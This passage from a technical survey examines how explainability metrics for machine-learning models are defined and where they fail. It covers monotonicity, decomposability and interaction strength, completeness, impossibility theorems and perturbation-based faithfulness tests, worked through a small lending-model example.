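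The mismatch between the verbal definition and the inequality predates BEExAI. It also appears in the source that Sithakoul and colleagues cite, *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021). *IG2* (2024) uses Liu and colleagues' benchmark and follows the verbal definition. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) credits the same benchmark but measures each feature's contribution separately, by removing it from the full input. In the lending model, the contributions are 5, 4, 1 and 0, which is the same order as the attribution, so the score is 1.

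In the paper that introduced effective complexity, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez define monotonicity as a correlation. They argue that a feature's importance should be proportional to how imprecise the prediction would be if its value were unknown:

$$e_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x^*),\, f(x^*_{\text{others}}, X_i)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here the other features keep their actual values, feature i varies, and ℓ measures the error. The score is Spearman's correlation between these errors and the sizes of the attributions. It compares only rankings, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If a coin flip sets the unknown feature, the average errors in the lending model are 2.5 points for income, 2 for savings, 0.5 for the payment record and 0 for the pension. This order matches the order of the attributions, so the score is 1.

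Seth, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *xai_evals*, write that monotonicity checks whether attributions are consistent with the direction of change in the model's output. Their formula doesn't use the output at all:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\operatorname{sign}(a_i) = \operatorname{sign}(a_{i+1})\bigr]$$

This measure is the share of neighbouring features whose attributions a<sub>i</sub> have the same sign. The lending attribution scores 2/3, because the pension's zero has a different sign from the payment record's 1. If the lender moved the pension column next to income, the list would become (4, 0, 3, 1) and the score would fall to 1/3, even though the model and the explanation would be the same.

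The table applies these definitions to the Shapley attribution and to the false attribution from the discussion of sparsity, which assigns the whole decision to the unused pension feature. Ties between features are broken in the order a, b, c.

| Definition of monotonicity | Shapley (4, 3, 1, 0) | False (0, 0, 0, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Arya and colleagues: least important first, output never falls | pass | pass |
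| Sithakoul and colleagues, in words: most important first, gains never grow | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Sithakoul and colleagues, formula: most important first, gains never shrink | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| BEExAI code comments: least important first, gains never shrink | 1 | 1/3 |
| *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*: separate contributions in the same order | 1 | 2/3 |
| Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez: correlation with uncertainty | 1 | −0.77 |
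| Seth and colleagues: neighbouring signs match | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Two of the definitions can't tell the explanations apart, and the printed BEExAI formula prefers the false one.

Other papers define monotonicity differently. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes it as a correlation between the prediction and the importance scores. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) lists it as a measure of faithfulness, but gives an inequality that compares the model's outputs for two inputs and contains no attributions. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023), Stassin, Englebert and colleagues sensibly treat the versions by Arya and colleagues and by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez as separate metrics, and the two did not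 correlate significantly across all the models and datasets they tried.

### Whether a failure is the explanation's fault

The Shapley attribution loses marks on the BEExAI test, as described in words, because of the 2-point bonus for having both income and savings. Whichever of the two comes second adds 4 or 5 points, including the bonus, while no earlier feature can add more than 3. Every ranking of the four features therefore breaks the rule at least once, so the lost marks are not evidence against the Shapley ranking. The test also fails to detect a real mistake, since ranking savings above income also scores 2/3.

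The violation also depends on the baseline. Liu and colleagues fill in absent features with their expected values instead of zeros. If the four lending features are independent coin flips, the gains become 2, 2, 0.5 and 0. These never increase, so the violation disappears even though the model and the ranking are the same.

If a model has no interactions, a failure does count against the explanation. Each feature then contributes the same amount in any order, so a gain out of sequence means the attribution has ranked two features wrongly. Arya and colleagues attach a similar condition to their test, in which the probability should rise if the features are independently and positively correlated with the decision.

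When that condition doesn't hold, their test can reject a reasonable explanation. For the lender that uses 4a + 3b + c − 5ab, the Shapley attribution is (1.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Adding the features from least to most important gives outputs of 0, 0, 3, 4 and 3, so the attribution fails because the output drops at the last step. For the original lender, every ranking passes, because switching a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers the score. In both cases the result depends more on whether the model is monotone than on whether the explanation is right.

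Varying one feature at a time doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose another lender gives 10 points to anyone who has a regular income or a guarantor, and 1 point for a clean payment record. For an applicant with all three, the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 1. But if the guarantor is known, not knowing the income doesn't change the score, and vice versa. The average errors are 0, 0 and 0.5, so the correlation is −1, the worst possible. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that attributions with the wrong order give incorrect importances. That is hard to accept here, since income and the guarantor account for 10 of the applicant's 11 points. They acknowledge that this metric considers features only individually.

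Liu and colleagues warn that tests measuring each feature against a single set of other features can be unreliable for highly nonlinear models. They still recommend their monotonicity test for studying the cumulative effect of adding features.

A negative attribution is easier to judge if the model itself is monotone. If raising a feature never lowers the output, and the input's values are at least as high as the baseline's, the feature shouldn't get a negative attribution. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) proves that Shapley values computed with a baseline always meet this condition. Integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a path from the baseline to the input, also meets it but fails a stronger condition that applies to each change in the feature. A violation is an error whether or not the features interact. But the condition only catches wrong signs, so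 the false attribution (0, 0, 0, 8), which has no negative numbers, passes.

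## Decomposability and the measurement of interactions

The lending model's 2-point bonus for having both income and savings caused most of the problems in the monotonicity tests. A model with many such interactions is hard to understand one part at a time. Decomposability is how far people can split a model into parts that each make sense on their own and together make up the whole.

### Lipton's definition

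*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a decomposable model as one in which each input, parameter and calculation "admits an intuitive explanation". For example, a branch of a decision tree might stand for patients with high blood pressure. Because the inputs must also be understandable, a model with anonymous features is not decomposable, however simple its formula is.

The lending model does well by this standard, since each of its terms assigns points for something an applicant has. But the definition doesn't produce a score. It doesn't specify who has to find the explanation intuitive, or how to rate a model with nine clear parts and one obscure one. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that nobody has prescribed a way to measure decomposability. Its survey asked people how a formula behaves when one variable changes,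 and recorded whether they answered correctly.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses decomposability only to sort models into types. Its definition requires that people can analyse the components independently, which is narrower than Lipton's but easier to turn into a formula. The measures below apply this idea to the function from inputs to outputs. They do not cover a network's internal parts, which other researchers try to separate into circuits or learned features.

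### Splitting a model into effects

Functional decomposition writes a model as a constant, plus an effect for each feature, plus an effect for each pair, and so on up to one effect for all p features together:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \dots + f_{1\dots p}(x)$$

The single-feature terms are called main effects and the rest are interactions. The lending formula, f = 3a + 2b + c + 2ab, already has this form, with a constant of 0, three main effects and one interaction.

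It is not the only possible decomposition of the model, though. As Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, point out, one can move amounts between the components without changing the total, so a unique answer needs an extra rule. One common rule is that every effect must average zero over the values of each feature in it. If the four lending features are independent coin flips, this gives

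$$f = 3.5 + 4\left(a-\tfrac12\right) + 3\left(b-\tfrac12\right) + \left(c-\tfrac12\right) + 2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(b-\tfrac12\right).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives the original formula. Income is now worth 4 points instead of 3, because half of all applicants have savings and so income brings an average bonus of 1 point. For the applicant who has all four features, the two versions are:

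| Starting point | Constant | a | b | c | a and b together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero baseline | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Average applicant | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |

### Measuring the parts

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) bases three measures on this idea. They need only the model's outputs, so researchers can use them to compare a neural network with a decision tree.

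The first measure is the number of features used, estimated from a sample of records. On decision trees for Boston house prices, the estimate was off by an average of 0.28 features with 10 sampled records and exactly right with 500.

The second is interaction strength, or IAS. A full decomposition of a model with 30 features has over a billion terms, so Molnar and colleagues estimate only the main effects and treat everything left over as interaction. Their estimates use accumulated local effects, a method that averages how the output changes over small steps in one feature and adds up the changes. If f<sub>main</sub> is the constant plus all the main effects, then

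$$IAS = \frac{\sum_{i}\bigl(f(x^{(i)}) - f_{\text{main}}(x^{(i)})\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i}\bigl(f(x^{(i)}) - f_0\bigr)^2}$$

where f<sub>0</sub> is the average prediction and i runs over the records. IAS is 0 if the main effects reproduce the model exactly.

If the features in the lending model are independent coin flips, the main effects have variances of 4, 2.25 and 0.25, and the interaction has a variance of 0.25. The total is 6.75, so IAS is 0.25/6.75, or about 3.7%. But for the applicant with all four features, the bonus supplies 2 of the 8 points, or 25%. Someone who read only the global score would underestimate how much the interaction matters for this applicant.

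Part of the gap comes from the starting point. Measured from the average applicant, the interaction accounts for 0.5 of the remaining 4.5 points, or 11%. The rest of the gap comes from squaring, which shrinks small effects relative to large ones.

The third measure, main-effect complexity (MEC), is the number of parameters needed to draw a feature's main effect with straight lines. Molnar and colleagues add lines until they explain at least 95% of the variance in the effect. They then average over the features, weighting each by the variance V<sub>j</sub> of its main effect:

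$$MEC = \frac{\sum_j V_j\,MEC_j}{\sum_j V_j}$$

Each main effect in the lending model needs one slope, so its MEC is 1. The wheat yields of 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 tonnes at rising levels of rainfall need two sloping lines, so the MEC is 3, counting the two slopes and the height at which the second line starts. A single average slope would be 0, which would wrongly suggest that rainfall has no effect.

Schneider and colleagues count interactions instead of measuring their strength. In their definition, features j and k interact unless the model is the sum of one function that ignores j and another that ignores k. NI is the share of pairs that interact:

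$$NI(f) = \frac{\bigl|\{\{j,k\} : \text{features } j \text{ and } k \text{ interact}\}\bigr|}{p(p-1)/2}$$

The lending model has six pairs of features, and only income and savings interact, so its NI is 1/6. The lender that uses 4a + 3b + c − 5ab also has an NI of 1/6, but its IAS is 64% because its interaction is strong enough to reverse the effect of savings.

Counting pairs would understate interactions among three or more features, so Schneider and colleagues assume that if j interacts with k, and k with l, then j and l interact too. If the original lender added a bonus for having both savings and a clean payment record, NI would rise to 3/6, although only two pairs would interact. Schneider and colleagues find interactions in tree-based models by inspecting the splits, which could also overcount them. If they counted every pair that shares a path, a tree version of the lending model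 that splits on income, savings and missed payments in turn would have an NI of 3/6 instead of 1/6.

Neither NI nor IAS identifies which features interact. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes an older measure that does, Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic. For each feature, it measures the share of the output's variance due to interactions with the other features. In the lending model, that share is 3.7% each for income and savings, and 0 for the other two features. Herbinger and colleagues note that it is unclear which values count as high, even though the scale runs from 0 to 1.

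### What the measures found

Molnar and colleagues applied their measures to seven kinds of model on four datasets. The table gives some of their results for predicting the age of abalone, a shellfish, and the temperature at which materials become superconducting. Lower errors are better, but errors can be compared only within the same dataset.

| Data | Model | Squared error | Features | IAS | MEC |
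|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | Linear model | 337.4 | 81 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Superconductors | Random forest | 167.4 | 81 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Superconductors | Tree of depth 2 | 417.6 | 3 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Abalone | Linear model | 4.9 | 8 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Abalone | Support vector machine | 4.6 | 8 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| Abalone | Random forest | 4.6 | 8 | 0.30 | 1.7 |

The measures were most useful on the abalone data. The support vector machine and the random forest had the same error, but the support vector machine had simpler main effects and weaker interactions, so Molnar and colleagues suggest preferring it. On a third dataset, of bicycle rentals, even the random forest had an IAS of only 0.06, which suggests that main effects describe those data well.

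The results for superconductors are less reassuring. The tree of depth 2 has an IAS of 0.22, close to the random forest's 0.25, although a person could read the whole tree in seconds. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore a model's structure and can be large for short trees. IAS also doesn't distinguish one strong interaction between two features from a complicated interaction among ten.

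They also searched for models that predict the quality of 4,870 white wines, trying to reduce error and all three measures at once. The search produced 27 models, none of them better than another on every criterion. The most accurate model had an average error of 0.41 on a ten-point scale and an IAS of 0.64. Among models with an IAS of 0.2 or less, the lowest error was 0.52.

The argument for low IAS is that common explanations average over interactions. Herbinger and colleagues describe a model of bicycle rentals in which the effect of the hour differs between working days and other days, which a chart of the average effect hides. In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues with three models, the average curves represented individual records less well as IAS rose. This is good evidence that interactions make these charts less accurate, but neither example tests whether people understand a model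 with a low IAS any better.

### Attributions that add up

A feature attribution has no separate place for interactions, so it has to divide them among the features or leave them out. Completeness is the requirement that the attributions φ<sub>j</sub> add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - f(x_{\text{baseline}})$$

Some methods use the average output over many baselines instead of the output for a single baseline. For the lending applicant, removing one feature at a time fails this requirement because the drops of 5, 4, 1 and 0 points include the bonus twice and add up to 10 instead of 8. The Shapley values of 4, 3, 1 and 0 add up to 8 because they split the bonus equally.

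Hiabu and colleagues prove that this holds generally. With their rule for separating the components, the version of Shapley values that averages over absent features gives each feature its main effect, half of every two-way interaction, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. They also show that these parts can cancel each other out. In the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with standardised features whose correlation is 0.3, an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7 gives the first feature a main effect of 0.4 and an interaction share of −0.4. The two sum to a Shapley value of 0, so a reader might conclude that the model ignored the feature.

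Completeness helps catch mistakes in a calculation. For the lending applicant, integrated gradients should give (4, 3, 1, 0). A program that mistakenly measured the model's slopes only at the baseline, instead of along the whole path to the input, would return (3, 2, 1, 0), which adds up to 2 points too few.

But an attribution can be complete and still give points to the wrong features. The false attribution (0, 0, 0, 8), which gives all the credit to the unused pension, also adds up to 8. An incomplete explanation is also not necessarily bad. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes that a counterfactual explanation, which lists changes that would alter the prediction, has nothing that must add up. And if the applicant wants to know how many points they would lose without the savings, the right answer is the 4 in the incomplete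 list, whereas the Shapley value is 3.

### Impossibility theorems

The theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) apply to methods that are both complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

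Suppose two lenders score applicants only on savings, and an applicant has $10,000. The first lender gives 0.8 points per $1,000. The second gives 1 point per $1,000 up to $9,000 and subtracts 1 point for each $1,000 above that. Both scores are 0 for no savings and 8 for this applicant, so with a baseline of zero, any complete method must give savings an attribution of 8 under both lenders. Saving another $1,000 would raise the first score to 8.8 and lower the second to 7. The applicant therefore can't tell from the attribution whether saving more would raise the score.

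The main theorem generalises this example. A user sees an attribution and has to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input, such as rising or falling. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest chance across those with the second. For every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its attributions,

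$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always choosing the first behaviour gives 1 and 0. These two strategies already reach the limit, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee to beat guessing.

The theorem assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough, which is typically true of neural networks. It also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that features take more than a few values. The theorem therefore does not cover the original lending model, which has four yes/no features.

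The guarantee concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tried to address this by proving that, for a simple family of one-feature models with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction more than 25% but less than 50% of the time, which is poor but better than chance.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Predictions from Shapley values and integrated gradients were about as accurate as random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the input, such as its slope, sometimes did much better on tabular data but not on images. The image tests covered only single pixels, so they provide little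 evidence about whether a heat map can identify a larger region.

Several later papers dispute how much the theorems matter. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that a simple attribution can't represent a highly nonlinear model. But the savings example needs only two straight lines, so the problem isn't confined to very complicated models. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves that attributions fail on some simple functions of correlated features, and proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. In the lending model, income and savings together would get 7 points and the payment record 1, for a total of 8, and removing the pair lowers the score by 7. However, the applicant no longer learns what savings contribute alone.

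Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, blame the requirements themselves. They consider completeness and the rule that an unused feature must get zero too restrictive, and keep only linearity. They prove that for smooth models, any method that meets all three requirements and one technical condition gives roughly the model's slope times the distance from the baseline. The more the model curves, the further the attribution can be from that value. So complete methods should largely agree on nearly linear models, where they are also most likely to be right.

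Another response is to narrow the set of possible models. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could plausibly be the true one. By this standard, Shapley-based explanations are uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, and slopes are uninformative when it could be any differentiable function. Both can become informative under stronger assumptions. For example, if the lender guarantees that more savings never lower the score, the second lender above is impossible. But then the applicant already knows from the guarantee, without an attribution, that saving more won't hurt.

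Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out about a model and then querying it directly. They estimate that testing whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels would take about 20,000 queries, assuming a limit on how fast its output can change. The test would never raise a false alarm and would detect real sensitivity over 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical only for narrow questions.

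Completeness is therefore a reasonable requirement for dividing a score relative to a chosen baseline. But it is a poor measure of faithfulness, and an attribution that satisfies it may still not reliably predict what would happen if a feature changed.

### The choice of output, data and features

All these measures depend on which output the researcher decomposes. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a score of 5 or more, which means anyone with both income and savings. The interaction accounts for 3.7% of the variance in the scores but a third of the variance in the approvals.

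Logistic regression, a standard model for predicting yes/no outcomes, has a similar problem. It adds up its features' effects in log-odds, a rescaled form of probability, so it has no interactions on that scale. On the probability scale, however, each feature's effect depends on the others. In an example from *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024), the same change to one feature raises one person's risk from 10% to about 36% and another's from 25% to about 63%. In the paper's study of 36 people, skilled participants couldn't reliably work out the predictions of small logistic models from the weights. They did much better with an approximation that adds up effects in probabilities.

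The measured interaction can also depend on the data. If 90% of the lender's applicants had savings instead of half, IAS would fall from 3.7% to 1.3%. If income and savings always occurred together in the records, the formula 4a + 3b + c would give every applicant in them the correct score, so a measure based on those records could find no interaction. NI would still be 1/6, because it includes applicants who don't appear in the data. Correlated features also make the decomposition harder to define. Herbinger and colleagues explain that the standard rule for making it unique assumes independent features, and that dependent features need a different rule.

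Finally, whether a model has interactions depends on how its inputs are divided into features. If the lender replaced the income and savings fields with a single field that had four options (neither, income only, savings only, both), NI and IAS would both be 0, even though every applicant would get the same score as before. The complexity would move into the main effect of the new field.

Retraining a model with different features can also change what one of its parts seems to mean. Lipton warns that a linear model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Presumably this is because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated. Either weight would be easy to read, but a reader who took a positive weight as the vaccine's effect would conclude that vaccination causes flu.

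## Faithfulness tests that change the input

The scores in an attribution can add up to the right total and still be assigned to the wrong features, so a test of faithfulness has to involve running the model. The usual procedure is to change the features rated as important, rerun the model and measure how much the output changes. Researchers who study circuits do much the same with parts of a network.

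Effective complexity and most versions of attribution monotonicity also change the input, but the tests below are more common. These tests differ mainly in how many features they change at once and whether they use the sizes of the attributions or only their order.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018) introduced two tests for heat maps of photographs. It objected to the older practice of comparing a heat map with a box a person had drawn around the object, arguing that such a box cannot show what caused the model's decision.

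The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and plots the model's output after each step. If the heat map is right, the output falls early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a good heat map makes the output rise early and the area is large. Joining the points with straight lines gives

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_{-(k-1)}) + f(x_{-k})}{2}$$

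where n is the number of features and x<sub>−k</sub> is the input without its k most important features. The insertion score is the same sum for inputs that contain only the top k features.

An earlier measure is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. It averages the drops in output over L removals, counting the starting point as a drop of zero:

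$$AOPC = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x) - f(x_{-k})\bigr)$$

The result is then averaged over all the images. A higher AOPC is better.

The lending model, f = 3a + 2b + c + 2ab, can replace the image classifier as the example, with features removed by setting them to zero. The table compares the Shapley attribution with the false one, which gives all the credit to the pension, a feature the model doesn't use.

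| | Shapley (4, 3, 1, 0) | False (0, 0, 0, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs during deletion | 8, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 8, 8, 3, 1, 0 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 2 | 4 |
| Outputs during insertion | 0, 3, 7, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 3, 7, 8 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| AOPC (higher is better) | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The Shapley attribution scores best on all three tests. Removing the features in a random order gives an average AOPC of 4.33, so the false attribution does worse than chance. None of the sparsity measures could detect this. But like effective complexity, the curves depend only on the order of the features, so they can't detect wrong amounts.

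The scores also depend on when the test stops. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies go through all the pixels, but some use only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of the image, with random values. Stopping early makes sense if only the highest-ranked pixels matter, but the result can't be compared with a score for the whole image.

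Deletion and insertion can also favour different explanations. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that its own method scored better on deletion with sharp maps and better on insertion with spread-out ones. The paper prefers deletion because its first few steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black image.

Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of heat map on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, had the highest AOPC on all three. They also tracked AOPC during a network's training and found that it rose and fell with the network's accuracy. They saw this link as a possible way to judge networks without labelled data. The link also means that a difference in AOPC between two studies may come from the networks rather than the explanations.

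### Removing or keeping a selected set

For text, an explanation is often a selection of words, called a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, score a rationale r with two formulas:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Here m is the probability the model gives its predicted class, x∖r is the text without the rationale, and m(r) is that probability for the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should lose confidence without the words it relied on. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name.

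In the lending example, we can use the score in place of a probability. Suppose the explanation selects income and savings. Removing them lowers the output from 8 to 1, so comprehensiveness is 7. Keeping only them lowers the output from 8 to 7, so sufficiency is 1. An explanation that selects only the pension has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 8, the worst possible values for both.

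The two formulas can disagree about a good explanation if the features overlap. Consider the lender that gives 10 points for either a regular income or a guarantor, and 1 point for a clean payment record. Suppose an applicant has all three and the explanation selects only the income. Sufficiency is 1, which is nearly ideal, but comprehensiveness is 0 because the applicant still gets the 10 points for having a guarantor.

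An explanation that selects every feature gets a perfect score on both formulas, so a test has to fix the explanation's length. If a method gives every word a number, DeYoung and colleagues either select as many of the top-ranked words as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the test scores from selecting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

They compared three ways of ranking words against a random ranking. On film reviews, removing the top words according to LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input, lowered the probability by 0.187 on average. Removing random words lowered it by 0.058. On articles about medical trials, they also tested attention weights, which are numbers inside a network that set how much each word counts in a calculation. The words with high attention agreed fairly well with the passages that people had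 marked, scoring 0.506 against 0.014 for a random ranking, but removing them had no more effect than removing random words. People would find the explanation from the attention weights convincing, but the test gave no evidence that it was faithful. However, this model was also poor at the task itself.

The two formulas also gave conflicting results in practice. When the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, attention scored better than the random ranking on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.583 against 0.487). Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two formulas and infidelity, described below, can reverse one another's rankings.

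### Testing the sizes of the attributions

Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues, uses the numbers as well as their order. It removes many different sets of features, all of the same size, and correlates the total attribution of each set with the resulting drop in output:

$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{-S})\Bigr)$$

The lending model has six pairs of features. Removing one pair at a time lowers the output by 7 (a and b), 6 (a and c), 5 (a and d), 5 (b and c), 4 (b and d) and 1 (c and d). The Shapley values for the same pairs add up to 7, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1, so the correlation between these sums and the drops in output is 0.97. For the false attribution, it is −0.71.

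A correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every attribution leaves it unchanged. Adding a constant to every attribution doesn't change it either, because all the sets have the same size. The attribution (5, 4, 2, 1), which gives a point to the unused pension, also scores 0.97. With many features there are too many sets to try them all, so Bhatt and colleagues use a random sample and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

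Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error. Their infidelity measure is

$$INFD = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where I is a random change to the input and I<sup>⊤</sup>φ is the drop that the attribution predicts for it. Zero is a perfect score. The attribution here is the effect per unit of change. In the lending example each removed feature changes by exactly 1, so the predicted drop is just the sum of the attributions of the removed features.

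Suppose the test removes one feature at a time, chosen at random. The actual drops are 5, 4, 1 and 0. The attribution (5, 4, 1, 0), which comes from removing each feature alone, therefore has an infidelity of 0. The Shapley attribution is wrong by 1 point for income and 1 for savings, so its infidelity is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The result changes if the test removes more features at once:

| Features removed together | Shapley (4, 3, 1, 0) | One-at-a-time (5, 4, 1, 0) | False (0, 0, 0, 8) |
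|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 26.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 30.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 19.5 |
| All 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The last row only checks whether the attributions add up to 8, which is the completeness requirement, so the false attribution passes.

Yeh and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the changes replace one feature at a time with zero, the attributions from one-at-a-time removal have the lowest infidelity. If the changes are tiny, the model's slopes have the lowest. If the distribution of changes favours removing very few features or nearly all of them, the Shapley values do. Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength, since one formula covers many methods and can suggest new ones. But it also means that a researcher who picks the distribution of changes has largely picked which method will score best, so readers can learn little from a low infidelity score unless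 the changes are described.

### What replaces a removed feature

Most models need a value for every feature, so "removing" one means overwriting it with a baseline. The calculations above used zero. With a baseline of one half, removing income and savings gives an output of 1.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 4, so comprehensiveness falls from 7 to 4 even though the model and the explanation are the same.

Zero and one half are both legitimate baselines. The zero baseline compares the applicant with someone who has neither a regular income nor savings, and the half baseline compares them with a typical applicant. No applicant has half a regular income, but in this model the half baseline gives the same answer as averaging over applicants whose income and savings are each set by an independent coin flip.

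A zero baseline also can't remove something that is already zero. Take an applicant who has income, savings and a pension but has missed a payment, and so scores 7. Replacing the payment record with zero changes nothing, so no explanation can do better in such a test by mentioning the missed payment, even though it lowered the applicant's score by a point and may be what they most need to know. With a baseline of one half, the same replacement raises the score to 7.5. Similarly, a black baseline can't remove black objects from a photograph.

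Researchers use many baselines. Bhatt and colleagues mention an input for which the model's output is about zero, the average of the training data, and values from a generative model. Sithakoul and colleagues add the median, values from other records, a record with a different label, and the record furthest from the one being explained. They use zero in their benchmark because it tends to bring a neural network's prediction close to zero, and they leave studying the effect of this choice to later research. Samek and colleagues use random values because they consider a region highly relevant if overwriting it in arbitrary ways lowers the score.

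Removing scattered pixels from an image may take away very little information, since the neighbouring pixels contain almost the same information. Yeh and colleagues therefore prefer to remove whole squares.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the idea of faithfulness leaves choices such as the baseline open, and that they have to be justified from the setting. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the decision. The right baseline there depends on whom the applicant should be compared with under the law, which no formula can settle.

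### Inputs unlike anything in training

The main objection to all these tests is that a photograph with grey holes in it is unlike anything in the training data. If the output drops sharply, the missing pixels may have been important, or the model may be reacting to the holes.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because the changed inputs are unfamiliar to it. They took a network that classified 76.68% of photographs correctly and replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, with the average colour. Its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network of the same design on photographs damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. So the remaining 10% still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and most of the drop came from the first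 network's unfamiliarity with the damage.

Tables have the same problem. If income and pension always appear together in the lender's records, removing only the income creates an applicant with a pension and no income, a combination not found in the records. The lending formula still gives a sensible result for this applicant, but a neural network trained on the records could return almost anything.

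In one reading-comprehension dataset that DeYoung and colleagues used, the text model was more confident on average when it saw only the words LIME had picked than when it saw the full passage. The rest of the passage may have been evidence against the answer, or the model may respond strangely to fragments, and we can't tell which from the sufficiency score.

Someone who wants a good score can exploit this. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects whether a text is whole or cut up and adjusts the classifier's output accordingly. On the articles about medical trials, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.13 to 0.61, while the classifier's accuracy measure stayed at 58.2. It raised the score of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65, far above the 0.16 that LIME, the best method, achieved without the wrapper.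 Although an ordinary developer wouldn't build such a wrapper, the experiment shows that comprehensiveness depends on how a model handles inputs it will never receive in use, and nothing in normal training controls that.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called ROAR, short for remove and retrain. An attribution method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance. The researcher replaces the top 10% with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The researcher then repeats the procedure for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. The better the attribution method, the further accuracy should fall, because even a network trained on altered images can't recover the information that was removed.

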